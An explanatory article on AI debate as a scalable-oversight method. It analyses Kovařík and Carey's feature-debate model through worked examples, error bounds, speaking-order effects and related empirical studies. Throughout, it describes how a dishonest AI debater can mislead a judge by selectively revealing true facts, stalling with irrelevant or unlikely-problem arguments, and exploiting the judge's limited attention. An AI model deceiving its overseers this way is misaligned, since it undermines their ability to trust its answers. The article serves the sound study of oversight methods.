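# When AI debate can reveal the truth: feature debates with known importance weights versus independent evidence

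## What is a feature debate, and when does it count as finding the truth?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then argue before a judge, normally a person, who decides which made the better case. The winner is rewarded, and the hope is that training on this reward teaches both systems to give answers that hold up under attack. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

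The proposal responds to a weakness in a common way of training AI systems, in which a person rates a system's outputs and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works for a simulated robot doing a backflip, since people can recognise a good backflip without knowing how to program one. It works badly when an answer contains a flaw that the rater cannot find, because the flawed answer is then rated as highly as a sound one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. A reader of the finished paper may have no way of knowing that the agent calculated hundreds of subgroup statistics and wrote up the most surprising one. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and Li and colleagues still count debate among the primary approaches to it.

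### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game in which two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Debates are used during training; afterwards a user can ask a question and read the answer without a debate.

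In their running example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the arguments the agents chose to make, which are one path through a much larger tree of possible arguments.

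The scheme rests on what its three proposers call their central claim, that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. If that holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. In OpenAI's 2018 blog post on the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, Amodei and Irving compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury, and they listed several ways the scheme could fail. Self-play, in which a system trains against itself, might never reach optimal play. Human judges might be biased, or not clever enough to settle even the simplest point in dispute.

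In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) took up a narrower problem that mathematics can settle. They assumed that training has succeeded, so that both debaters play optimally, and that the judge reasons soundly about whatever facts come up. They then asked on which questions the winning answer is the true one. To study this, they defined a general framework for debates and, within it, a deliberately simple version called feature debate.

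### The pieces of the model

A world, w, is an infinite list of features. Each feature is an elementary fact written as a number between 0 and 1, with yes/no facts written as 0 or 1. The idea comes from an experiment by Irving and colleagues in which two programs argued over a picture of a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels. The picture corresponds to the world, and its pixels are the features. Both debaters see the whole list, but the judge starts out seeing none of it.

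The question is a function f that turns the whole list into one number between 0 and 1, and f(w) is the true answer. Such a function can represent "Is the claim true?", where f takes only the values 0 and 1, as well as "How likely is it?" and, after rescaling, any measurement. A question with several numerical parts splits into several debates. Most features in the list may be irrelevant to f, but the debaters can still bring them up.

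The two debaters first choose answers simultaneously, a₁ and a₂, each a number between 0 and 1. A coin flip decides who argues first, and they then take turns. An argument can only reveal the true value of a feature that neither debater has revealed before. Each round has one argument from each debater, so a debate of N rounds contains 2N arguments.

The judge enters the debate with a prior, the probabilities that the judge gives to the possible worlds before anyone has argued. Every revealed feature rules out the worlds that do not fit it. At the end, the judge's final belief, b, is the average of f over all the worlds that still fit, weighted by the prior:

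b = E[ f(w) | revealed features ]

The payoff follows from this number. Debater 1 receives

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and debater 2 receives the same amount with the sign reversed. A debater thus gains by the opponent's distance from the final belief and loses by its own. If the answers are 0.9 and 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.7, the first debater is 0.2 away and the second 0.3 away, so the first earns 0.1 and the second loses 0.1.

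The true answer f(w) does not appear in the payoff. Debaters do better when their answers are near the judge's belief b, so the truth affects the payoff only through the facts that shaped that belief. Because the debate is also zero-sum, any shift in b that helps one debater hurts the other, or else matters to neither. Each debater therefore has a reason to reveal what the other would prefer to leave out. Kovařík and Carey warn that this reason can vanish under less competitive rules. If both debaters were rewarded whenever both answers looked good, they could do well by keeping quiet about each other's mistakes.

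### Why the model is so simple

Debaters in this model cannot misstate a feature, although real ones could. The justification is that the judge can directly check any one feature per debate. If a debater lied about a value, the opponent would point to it, the judge would check it, and the liar would be penalized, so the threat of a single check is enough to keep an optimal debater from lying. Irving and colleagues reported the same effect in an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each player could reveal a single pixel. A player who chose not to use that pixel to settle a disputed claim effectively conceded it.

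That reasoning applies to facts a judge can look up, but not to forecasts or moral claims. A dishonest debater can still mislead the judge by choosing which true statements to show.

The model also assumes that the judge's prior matches the real frequencies of the possible worlds and that the judge applies probability correctly to the revealed facts. This assumption favors debate, but it is useful because any error in the model must then come from facts that stayed hidden and from slanted selection. Real judges make mistakes, and the damage may be out of proportion to the number of mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. It constructs problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes when every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force any learner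 to make on the order of d times k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, a good learner's error rate can fall to the rate of wrong feedback. This result does not affect Kovařík and Carey's theorems, because optimal debaters in a feature debate already know exactly how the judge will react, but it is a reason for caution about applying those theorems to an actual training run.

The judge is also selection-naive, meaning it treats each revealed fact as if it had simply turned up and ignores that an interested party picked it. Kovařík and Carey mention this assumption only in a footnote, but it is important because it makes the final belief depend only on which facts were revealed, so we can calculate b without a theory of the debaters' motives. It also makes the judge easier for selective debaters to mislead than an alert person would be.

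Finally, the judge hears at most 2N arguments. This limit is the most realistic part of the model, since human attention is limited, which is why debate is useful. A judge with unlimited patience could hear every relevant fact and would have no trouble finding the answer.

### Debate error and truth-promotion

The debater with the higher payoff wins, and a coin flip breaks ties. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the true answer f(w). It is on the same scale as the answers, so an error of 1 means the winning answer was "certainly no" when the truth was "yes", or the reverse.

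Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting within ε if the error never exceeds ε when both debaters play optimally, meaning that they play a Nash equilibrium. Optimal play is well defined because a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. The definition sets a worst-case standard, so the bound must hold in every world with nonzero prior probability, however optimal play unfolds there. With ε = 0, the debate is simply truth-promoting.

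By a milder standard, a debate is truth-promoting within ε in expectation if its average error is at most ε when the world is drawn at random from the prior. Which standard to use depends on the stakes. Someone settling many small questions can accept a low average error, but someone making a single grave decision would also want to limit the worst-case error.

### Two rounds on four references

Suppose an employer wants to know whether at least three of four referees recommended a job candidate. The four relevant features are yes/no facts, one per referee, and f is 1 if three or more are "yes" and 0 otherwise. The judge's prior treats each referee as equally likely to recommend or not, independently of the others. This gives sixteen equally likely combinations, five of which contain at least three recommendations, so the judge's initial probability that f is 1 is 5/16, or about 0.31.

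In the actual world, referees 1, 2 and 3 recommended the candidate and referee 4 did not. The true answer is 1. Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0, and Alice goes first.

| Argument | Revealed fact | What "yes" still requires | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | at least three of four | 5/16 ≈ 0.31 |
| 1, Alice | Referee 1 recommended | at least two of the other three | 1/2 |
| 2, Bob | Referee 4 did not | both of the other two | 1/4 |
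| 3, Alice | Referee 2 recommended | referee 3 | 1/2 |
| 4, Bob | The application ran to two pages | referee 3 | 1/2 |

Each belief comes from counting. After the first argument, for instance, the three unknown referees' verdicts have eight equally likely combinations, and four of those include two or more recommendations.

When Bob makes the last argument, the only relevant fact left is that referee 3 recommended the candidate, and revealing it would move the judge to 1. The rules allow any unrevealed feature, so Bob reveals the length of the application, which is irrelevant. A shrewder judge would guess that Bob chose it to avoid revealing something unfavorable, but the selection-naive judge doesn't consider why Bob chose it and stays at 0.5.

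Alice and Bob are now equally far from the final belief, so both earn zero. Bob could have done better by answering 0.5. Alice would still push the belief up and Bob would still push it down, so it would still end at 0.5, and Bob would win by half a point. Alice could gain in the same way. Once both answer 0.5, neither gains by changing their answer, and no other pair of answers has this property, so this is the equilibrium. The debate's answer is therefore 0.5 when the truth is 1, an error of 0.5.

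The same method works for the other fifteen worlds. Three more have exactly three recommendations, again with an error of 0.5. If all four referees recommended the candidate, one debater shows two recommendations while the other stalls twice, so the judge's belief ends at 3/4 and the error is 0.25. In the remaining eleven worlds, at least two referees declined to recommend. Two arguments are enough to show that, so the judge's belief falls to 0, which is correct.

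This debate is therefore truth-promoting within 0.5 in the worst case and within about 0.14 in expectation (four errors of 0.5 and one of 0.25, averaged over sixteen worlds). A judge who heard no arguments and stuck with 5/16 would be off by about 0.43 on average. The remaining errors all occur in worlds where the correct answer is "yes", because each debater can show only two facts, which are enough to refute "yes" but one short of proving it. A third round would eliminate the error.

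### Two kinds of question on which time matters less

The problem is the judge's limited patience, so adding rounds until everything relevant is revealed doesn't solve it. Kovařík and Carey therefore looked for questions on which a debate that stops early still has some guarantee, and they found two kinds.

When importance weights are known, everyone knows in advance a limit on how much each feature can change the answer, and these limits shrink along the list, for example by half at every step. Once the first few features are revealed, the hidden ones can change the answer only slightly. Either debater can reveal the important features without the other's help, so optimal play leaves the judge close to the truth. There is no such assurance with the four references, because any one of them can switch the answer from 0 to 1 when the other three split two to one.

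The second kind resembles weighing pros and cons. Once the fact in question is fixed, the features are statistically independent of one another; Kovařík and Carey mention questionnaire results from separate respondents. Such evidence is naturally measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between a claim's probability and that of its negation. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. On this scale, each independent piece of evidence shifts the judge by a fixed amount, whatever came before it, and the shifts add up. The references don't fit this pattern either. Alice's first recommendation moved the judge by 0.79, and her second, the same sort of fact about a different referee, by 1.10.

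When evidence is independent, optimal debaters present their strongest arguments, so none of a debater's unused arguments can be stronger than the weakest one that debater has used. This limits how much any single further argument could move the judge. The judge's distance from the truth then depends on how many arguments remain unheard and how far those on one side cancel those on the other.

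## How do optimal debaters play, and how wrong can the judge be if time runs out?

The four referees needed a separate calculation for each of sixteen worlds. Kovařík and Carey's Lemma 8 reduces any feature debate to two numbers, which determine which answers are optimal and how large the debate error can be.

### The two places a debate can end

Suppose the debaters have given different answers in a fixed world, with a₁ lower than a₂. Under the payoff rule, raising the judge's final belief b never lowers debater 2's payoff, and reducing b never lowers debater 1's. Debater 2 therefore pushes the belief as high as possible, and debater 1 pushes it as low as possible.

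Both debaters see every fact and every argument, so each can reason backwards from the end. The last speaker will reveal whichever remaining feature moves the belief furthest in the right direction. The speaker before can predict that and choose accordingly, and so on back to the opening argument. With optimal play, the final belief then depends only on who has the last word:

L = max min … max min b (the debater pushing down speaks last)

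U = min max … min max b (the debater pushing up speaks last)

Each max or min stands for one of the 2N arguments. L is never greater than U, because speaking last can't hurt a debater. The second speaker can follow the plan it would have used as first speaker, taking each step one turn later, when it knows at least as much and its opponent knows less. If the opponent has already revealed a feature the plan called for, the second speaker can use the spare argument on anything, since the plan already worked against every move the opponent might make.

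A coin flip decides the order, so the debate ends at L half the time and at U half the time. Debater 2's expected payoff is the average over the two:

½(|L − a₁| − |L − a₂|) + ½(|U − a₁| − |U − a₂|)

For any answer a, the distances to the two ends add up to |L − a| + |U − a| = (U − L) + 2d(a). Here d(a) is the distance from a to the interval between L and U, which is zero for an answer inside it. After substitution the U − L terms cancel, leaving

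d(a₁) − d(a₂)

Each debater's expected payoff is therefore the distance of the opponent's answer from the interval minus the distance of its own. If L is 0.3 and U is 0.7, a debater who answers 0.9 against an opponent's 0.5 expects to lose 0.2. Whatever the opponent does, answering outside the interval lowers a debater's expected payoff by the answer's distance from it, and answering inside does not, so the optimal answers are exactly those from L to U. Kovařík and Carey's published proof uses a formula for the second speaker's payoff that can fail when that speaker's answer lies outside the interval, but the lemma still holds, as the calculation above shows.

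The error bound follows at once. The winning answer lies in the interval, and any point in the interval can win, since both debaters may happen to choose it. The largest possible error in a given world is therefore the distance from the truth to the farther end:

max( |L − f(w)|, |U − f(w)| )

The truth can lie outside the interval. In the world where referees 1, 2 and 3 recommended the candidate, the debate ends at 0.5 whichever debater speaks first, so the interval is a single point, half a unit from the true answer.

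### When N rounds are enough

Proposition 9 states that an N-round feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features. Each debater has N arguments, enough to reveal all the relevant features without any help, and once they are out the judge's belief equals f(w). So the debater pushing up can guarantee a final belief of at least f(w) in either speaking order, and the debater pushing down can guarantee at most f(w). Together with L ≤ U, this gives

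f(w) ≤ L ≤ U ≤ f(w)

and every term must be equal. Both debaters then have to answer f(w).

The guarantee requires twice as many arguments as there are relevant features, because the debater whose case the truth would hurt may use all its arguments on trivia. A question with three relevant features therefore needs three rounds, or six arguments.

### One feature too many

Proposition 10 shows that this count can't be improved in general. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, an N-round debate can have an error of 1 in the worst world for one question, and an average error of 1/2 over all worlds for another.

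Suppose someone asks whether a bridge passed all four of its inspections. It did, but the judge starts out giving each inspection an independent 50% chance of a pass. The honest debater shows one pass per argument, while the opponent talks about the paintwork, which is irrelevant to the question.

| Rounds | Passes shown | Judge's final belief | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.875 |
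| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The speaking order makes no difference in any row. With K inspections and N rounds (N no greater than K), the belief ends at 1/2^(K−N). Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because the honest debater needs K arguments to prove the truth, while the liar needs none. If even one inspection had failed, the honest debater would have the advantage, since one argument would refute "all passed".

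With ten inspections and three rounds, if the bridge passed every inspection, the judge ends at 1/128 when the correct answer is 1, an error of 0.99. But only one world in 1,024 has ten passes. In all the others the debate ends at the correct answer, 0, so the average error is below 0.001.

One missing inspection leaves the judge at 1/2 here, so fair yes/no facts don't produce the error of 1 in Proposition 10. For that, Kovařík and Carey use features spread evenly between 0 and 1 and count a feature as true only if it equals exactly 1. The judge gives that coincidence no chance at all, so the belief stays at 0 until the last of the N + 1 features is out, even if every one so far was a 1. (Such a prior gives each exact world zero probability. The worst case then ranges over all worlds whose every neighborhood has some probability, and the world of all ones is among them.)

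The example doesn't depend on that oddity. If each inspection had only a 1 in 100 chance of a pass, one missing result would leave the judge at 0.01 and the error would be 0.99. The example also doesn't need a sudden jump from "no" to "yes". Kovařík and Carey point out that a smooth function, the product of the features each raised to a high power, produces nearly as large an error. With the 99th power and features spread evenly between 0 and 1, hiding one feature when all of them are 1 again leaves the judge's belief at 0.01. This function is extremely steep when all the features are near 1, so a small change in one feature can still change the answer by a lot.

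### Odd or even

The average error of 1/2 comes from a question that is hard in every world. Suppose each of three committee members votes yes with probability 1/2, and the question is whether the number of yes votes is odd. Someone who knows only two of the votes knows nothing about the answer, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

The four arguments in a two-round debate are enough to reveal all three votes, but one debater can prevent this. The truth is either 0 or 1 in every world, and one debater prefers a belief of 1/2 to the truth. That debater can keep the judge at 1/2 by using both of its arguments on irrelevant facts, since the opponent's two arguments can reveal only two votes. Both ends of the interval are therefore 1/2, so the only optimal answer is 1/2 and the error is 1/2 in all eight worlds. The judge also started at 1/2, so the debate doesn't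 improve the judge's answer. The same reasoning applies to N + 1 votes and N rounds.

The answer to the same question is very different when yes votes are rare. Suppose each of five members had a 1 in 100 chance of voting yes, and all five did.

| Yes votes revealed | Judge's belief that the total is odd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1 |

After each revelation, the judge assumes the current count of yes votes is final. The judge changes sides at every step and is at least 95 percent confident each time.

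In a two-round debate, the last speaker can make the count odd or even by revealing one more yes vote or stalling. Under optimal play, the judge's answer ends at 0.03 if the debater pushing it down speaks last and at 0.96 if the debater pushing it up does. All answers in between are also optimal. Because the full count of yes votes, five, is odd, the judge's error can be as large as 0.97.

This world has a probability of one in ten billion. In the 95 percent of worlds where nobody voted yes, the same debate ends within 0.03 of the truth. A judge whose prior matches the real frequencies would almost never swing back and forth like this, though Kovařík and Carey warn that this might become normal with a biased judge.

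### Stalling with a true fact

A debater can also waste the opponent's time with relevant facts. Suppose the question is whether a drug trial produced valid data. The data are valid if the staff followed the protocol, unless a freezer failed while the samples were inside it. The judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the staff followed the protocol. The probability that the freezer failed is 1 in 100, as is the probability that staff had already moved the samples elsewhere. In fact, the staff followed the protocol, the freezer failed, and the samples had been moved in time, so the data are valid.

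The judge's belief in the honest debater's answer starts at about 0.5. The honest debater shows that the staff followed the protocol, and the belief rises to 0.99. The opponent reveals the freezer failure, and it drops to 0.01. The honest debater then shows that the samples were elsewhere, and it reaches 1. The honest debater has needed two arguments to settle a question that would otherwise have taken one. If the debate had only one round, the honest debater would do best to use its only argument on the samples. That would make the freezer failure harmless but leave the protocol unsettled, so the belief would end at 0.5.

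The honest side does worse when its explanation takes more arguments than the accusation. Suppose the samples came in three batches, and the data survive the freezer failure only if staff had moved all three. Each batch had a separate 1 in 100 chance of having been moved, and staff did move all three. The honest side needs three arguments to answer one, plus a fourth for the protocol. In a two-round debate, the judge's belief ends at 0.005 in either speaking order, although the true answer is 1.

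Kovařík and Carey build this kind of trap into a question by attaching an "unlikely problem" and an "equally unlikely fix" to it. In their version, where the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pair doesn't affect the judge's belief until someone reveals the problem. A question can contain many of these pairs, so a dishonest debater can raise a new problem every turn until the rounds run out.

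### Would better rules save a short debate?

The judge in all these examples takes each revealed fact at face value. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) worked out how much a judge can gain by interpreting a short debate more cleverly, using a small case. Each of five equally important facts favors one of two outcomes. A listener wants the outcome that most of the facts favor, but has time to hear only two arguments. Debaters can't lie, and they can show only facts that favor their own side. Before the debate, the listener chooses a rule for which arguments will win, looking for the one that gives the wrong outcome in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

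Suppose only one debater speaks. If any two favorable facts are enough to win, the judge is wrong in the ten combinations where the speaker has exactly two. A better rule accepts a pair only if both facts come from the first three or both come from the last two. A speaker with three favorable facts always has such a pair, so the judge never rejects a speaker who deserves to win. The judge is wrong only in the four combinations where the speaker has exactly two favorable facts and they form an accepted pair. No other one-speaker rule does better.

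If the two debaters speak at the same time, with one argument each, the best possible rule makes five mistakes. If one debater speaks and the other replies, the best rule makes three, which is about 9 percent of the combinations. Part of the error therefore comes from the time limit, however well the listener reads the arguments.

Errors can disappear if the debaters are allowed to say more than "this fact is on my side". Glazer and Rubinstein mention a rule under which one debater names three favorable facts and loses if the opponent disproves any of them. Under that rule, the judge makes no mistakes and at most one fact has to be proved. Similar challenges also settle the bridge and committee questions in a few steps, but the judge still has to check something. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a minimum of log₂ n judge queries when the answer depends on n facts, or about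 20 queries for a million facts.

### What the last word is worth

Lemma 8 also determines the advantage of speaking second. Suppose the debaters give two optimal answers, a₁ < a₂, both inside the interval. If debater 2 speaks second, the judge's belief ends at U and debater 2's payoff is (U − a₁) − (U − a₂) = a₂ − a₁. If debater 1 speaks second, the belief ends at L and debater 1's payoff is (a₂ − L) − (a₁ − L), which is also a₂ − a₁. This last-mover advantage equals the distance between the two answers, so it can be as large as U − L.

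The coin flip makes the game fair on average. If the order were fixed, the second speaker would choose L or U at random and earn half the gap on average, no matter how well the first speaker played.

If the same question ends at L in one order of argument and at U in the other, at least one of those answers is wrong by half the gap or more. The larger error is smallest, at exactly half the gap, when the true answer is midway between them. Kovařík and Carey turn this into a practical test. If reversing the order changes the debaters' payoffs significantly, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

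However, payoffs are a poor measure of the gap. Two optimal debaters who both answer 0.5 get a payoff of zero in either order, even if the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.96. It is safer to assign them the answers 0 and 1, so that each has a reason to move the judge as far as possible toward its answer, and then compare the judge's final beliefs.

The test also works outside the model. If a judge says "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, one of those verdicts is wrong, whatever caused the difference and however badly the debaters argued.

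Real judges do show such differences, but in no consistent direction. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated 145 moral and opinion questions before an AI judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. That is the direction the feature debate predicts, and the paper gives a similar explanation: the second speaker sees the opponent's latest argument before replying, and the opponent cannot answer the second speaker's final argument. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study could measure the bias but not the resulting error.

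In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 human judges read AI-written debates about detective stories and named the culprit. They were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Kovařík and Carey had allowed for the possibility that speaking first helps, since an early argument can anchor a judge or frame what follows. But each story appeared in only one order, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from which stories were harder.

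When each side replies to the other, reversing the order of a debate properly means running it again, because the replies would make no sense if the same speeches were printed in the opposite order. When both sides write each round simultaneously, the same text can be shown in both orders, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did with each debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

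Measuring only how often the first speaker wins can also hide much of the effect of speaking order, because verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested AI judges on legal cases by reversing the order of the parties and their arguments. Individual verdicts changed substantially, by more than a steady preference for the first or second party could explain. To rule out randomness, the study compared these changes with how consistently the same models decided when they saw no arguments.

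### Why passing the test proves little

A large order effect is a reason to distrust a debate, but the judge can still be badly wrong when the order effect is small. With three fair committee votes and two rounds, the judge ends at 1/2 in both orders, and the error is 1/2. With ten inspections and three rounds, both orders leave the judge with a probability of only 0.008 that a sound bridge is sound, and the error is 0.99. Comparing the orders detects errors caused by an unanswered last word, but not errors caused by facts nobody had time to show, because those facts are missing in both orders.

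*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) reports a debate in which AI agents argued over whether documents were relevant to search queries. Changing which side went first left 654 of 676 labels the same. The other 22 split fairly evenly, with eight changing from "relevant" to "irrelevant" and 14 the other way. The comparison covers only cases in which the agents reached a consensus, where a strong order effect would be surprising anyway. The result is good evidence that speaking first brought no advantage in those cases, but the labels could be stable and still wrong, so their accuracy has to be checked separately against known answers.

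## How close does a debate get when each argument matters half as much as the last?

The bridge and the committee were hard cases because one unheard fact could overturn everything the judge had heard. In other questions, the unheard facts can change the answer only by a limited amount. Suppose a surveyor scores an old house between 0 and 1. The foundations count for half of the score, the roof for a quarter, the wiring for an eighth, and so on, with each feature counting half as much as the one before. A buyer who has heard the marks for the foundations, the roof and the wiring can be wrong about the total by at most an eighth.

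### A cap on every feature

Kovařík and Carey turn this into a condition on the question f. In words, changing feature i moves the answer by at most L/2^i, where L is a fixed number for the question. (L is now this constant, and no longer the lower end of the interval of final beliefs.) As a formula, for any two worlds w and w′,

|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ L × ( |w₁ − w′₁|/2 + |w₂ − w′₂|/4 + |w₃ − w′₃|/8 + … )

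Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steep a function can be. If L is 1 and the third feature goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the answer can change by at most 0.4/8, or 0.05.

The formula is stricter than the verbal statement because it applies to any number of feature changes at once. For the question "Does the list contain infinitely many 1s?", changing one feature never changes the answer, so no single feature matters, but a judge who has heard a million features knows nothing about the answer. The formula excludes this question because two worlds can agree on the first million features, which makes the right-hand side tiny, and still have opposite answers.

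The fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the answer can vary by at most L between any two worlds. Any question about a finite number of yes/no facts meets the condition if L is large enough, but the condition is useful only when L is small. With ten bridge inspections, the tenth alone can switch the answer from 1 to 0, so L/1,024 must be at least 1 and L must be at least 1,024. For the four references, L is 16. No L works for the question that counts a feature as true only if it equals exactly 1, because its answer jumps when the feature reaches 1.

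### One feature per argument

In the simplest version, each argument reveals a whole feature. Suppose the debater who wants to raise the judge's belief reveals features 1 to N in order, skipping any that the opponent has already revealed. This takes at most N arguments.

At the end, every world that still fits the revealed facts agrees with the real one on the first N features. It can differ only on the later ones, whose caps add up to

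L/2^(N+1) + L/2^(N+2) + … = L/2^N

The answer in every fitting world is therefore within L/2^N of the true answer, and so is the judge's final belief, because it is an average of those answers.

Either debater can carry out this plan alone. By the same reasoning as for Proposition 9, both ends of the interval of final beliefs are therefore within L/2^N of f(w), so the debate error is at most L/2^N by Lemma 8.

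Each extra round halves the bound, so doubling L means one more round is needed for the same bound. With L = 1, seven rounds bring the error below 1 percent. With L = 1,024 it takes seventeen, so the bound doesn't help with the ten inspections, which ten rounds would reveal in full. The bound also limits the last-mover advantage, because both ends of the interval are within L/2^N of the truth and so at most twice that far apart.

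The derivation doesn't use the judge's prior. Even a judge who starts with absurd expectations ends up inside the band if they rule out the worlds that don't fit what the debate revealed and average over the rest. The prior only affects where in the band they land.

The surveyor's score is f = w₁/2 + w₂/4 + w₃/8 + …, with L = 1. Suppose each mark is 0 or 1, and Alice argues for a high score while Bob argues for a low one. Because the score is a weighted sum of the marks, each debater shows the heaviest items that help its side, and the speaking order has no effect. The only optimal answer is then the judge's final belief.

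| Rounds | Guarantee, 1/2^N | Sound house, even-handed judge | Sound house, gloomy judge | Mixed house, even-handed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.495 | 0.0417 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.248 | 0.0104 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.124 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.0002 |

The last three columns give the debate error. In the sound house every mark is 1, so the true score is 1. Alice shows the foundations, then the roof, then the wiring. Any item Bob shows would help her, so he picks items so far down the list that they have almost no weight. The even-handed judge thinks each hidden mark is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and credits the house with half of the hidden weight, so the error is half the guaranteed maximum. The gloomy judge gives each hidden item a 1 in 100 chance of being sound, so the error is 99 percent of that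 maximum. The guarantee cannot be improved without knowing something about the judge.

As in the bridge debate, everything passes and the opponent stalls. After three rounds, the error was 0.99 for the bridge's ten inspections, but it is at most 0.125 for the house, however many items the surveyor has marked.

In the mixed house, the marks alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, and the true score is 2/3. Bob now has strong points too. Alice shows the foundations and Bob shows the roof, so N rounds settle the first 2N items and the error falls by a factor of four per round. The guarantee counts only half of the arguments because one debater may use the other half to stall. When the important evidence is split between the two sides, the error is much smaller than the guaranteed bound.

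### One binary digit per argument

A single argument may be too short to convey a whole feature. Kovařík and Carey give the example of learning a person's city but not their address. To model this, they write each feature in binary, so that 0.75 becomes 0.11. Each argument reveals one digit, and a debater must reveal a feature's digits in order. From the first digit, the judge learns whether the feature lies in the lower or upper half of its range, and each later digit halves what is left.

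Before anyone argues, feature i can move the answer by L/2^i. Once k of its digits are known, it can move the answer by only L/2^(i+k). The d-th digit of feature i therefore removes L/2^(i+d) of the uncertainty. The first digit of feature 1 removes the most, L/4. The second digit of feature 1 and the first digit of feature 2 each remove L/8. Three digits, one from each of the first three features, each remove L/16.

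A debater who takes the digits in order of value thus works on features 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, and so on. This is the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 in the proof of the paper's Proposition 13. After n such blocks, the debater has made 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 arguments, and feature i has n + 1 − i known digits. The remaining uncertainty has two parts:

- each of the first n features can still move the answer by L/2^(n+1), which makes nL/2^(n+1) altogether;
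- the features nobody has touched can move it by L/2^(n+1) + L/2^(n+2) + … = L/2^n, which is the same as 2L/2^(n+1).

The sum is L(n+2)/2^(n+1). As before, either debater can follow this order alone, and digits the opponent reveals can only reduce the uncertainty, so the debate error after n(n+1)/2 rounds is at most this sum. This part of the proof is correct. The full formula for the condition is necessary here, including its limit on the effect of small changes, because the judge often knows a feature only roughly.

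With L = 1, debaters who reveal whole features bring the error below 10 percent in four rounds and below 1 percent in seven. If they reveal single digits instead, they need seventeen rounds to get below 10 percent and forty-seven to get below 1 percent.

### Where the published bound fails

Proposition 13 itself states a tidier result, that the debate is truth-promoting within L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. To get there, the proof needs (n+2)/2^(n+1) to be at most 1/2^n, and it argues in two steps:

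(n+2)/2^(n+1) ≤ 2n/2^(n+1) ≤ 1/2^n

The first step is true only when n is at least 2, and the second only when n is at most 1, so no value of n makes both true. With n = 1 the chain becomes 3/4 ≤ 1/2 ≤ 1/2, and with n = 2 it becomes 1/2 ≤ 1/2 ≤ 1/4. No other proof could work either, because (n+2)/2^(n+1) is larger than 1/2^n for every n ≥ 1.

| Blocks, n | Rounds, N | What the proof supports, (n+2)/2^(n+1) | What the proposition claims, 1/2^⌊√N⌋ |
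|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 21 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 28 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 36 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 45 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

(Both bounds are for L = 1.)

The proposition's proof is faulty, and its conclusion is also false for short debates. In the example of the sound house, every mark can be written in binary as 0.111…, which equals 1. Suppose the judge gives each digit a 1 in 100 chance of being 1, and the debate lasts one round. Alice's best argument is to reveal the first digit of the foundations' mark, so the judge learns that this mark is at least 0.5. The judge now expects it to be 0.505 and every other mark to be 0.01, so the final belief is 0.505/2 + 0.01/2, or about 0.26. The true score is 1, so the error is about 0.74,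 more than the 0.5 the proposition allows.

With the same judge and house, the stated bound fails at 27 of the first 50 debate lengths, the last two being 49 and 50 rounds. The bound is correct from 51 rounds on because another step of the proof is loose. N rounds complete about √(2N) blocks, but the proof counts only √N of them. In a long debate, the uncounted blocks more than make up for the extra factor of n + 2.

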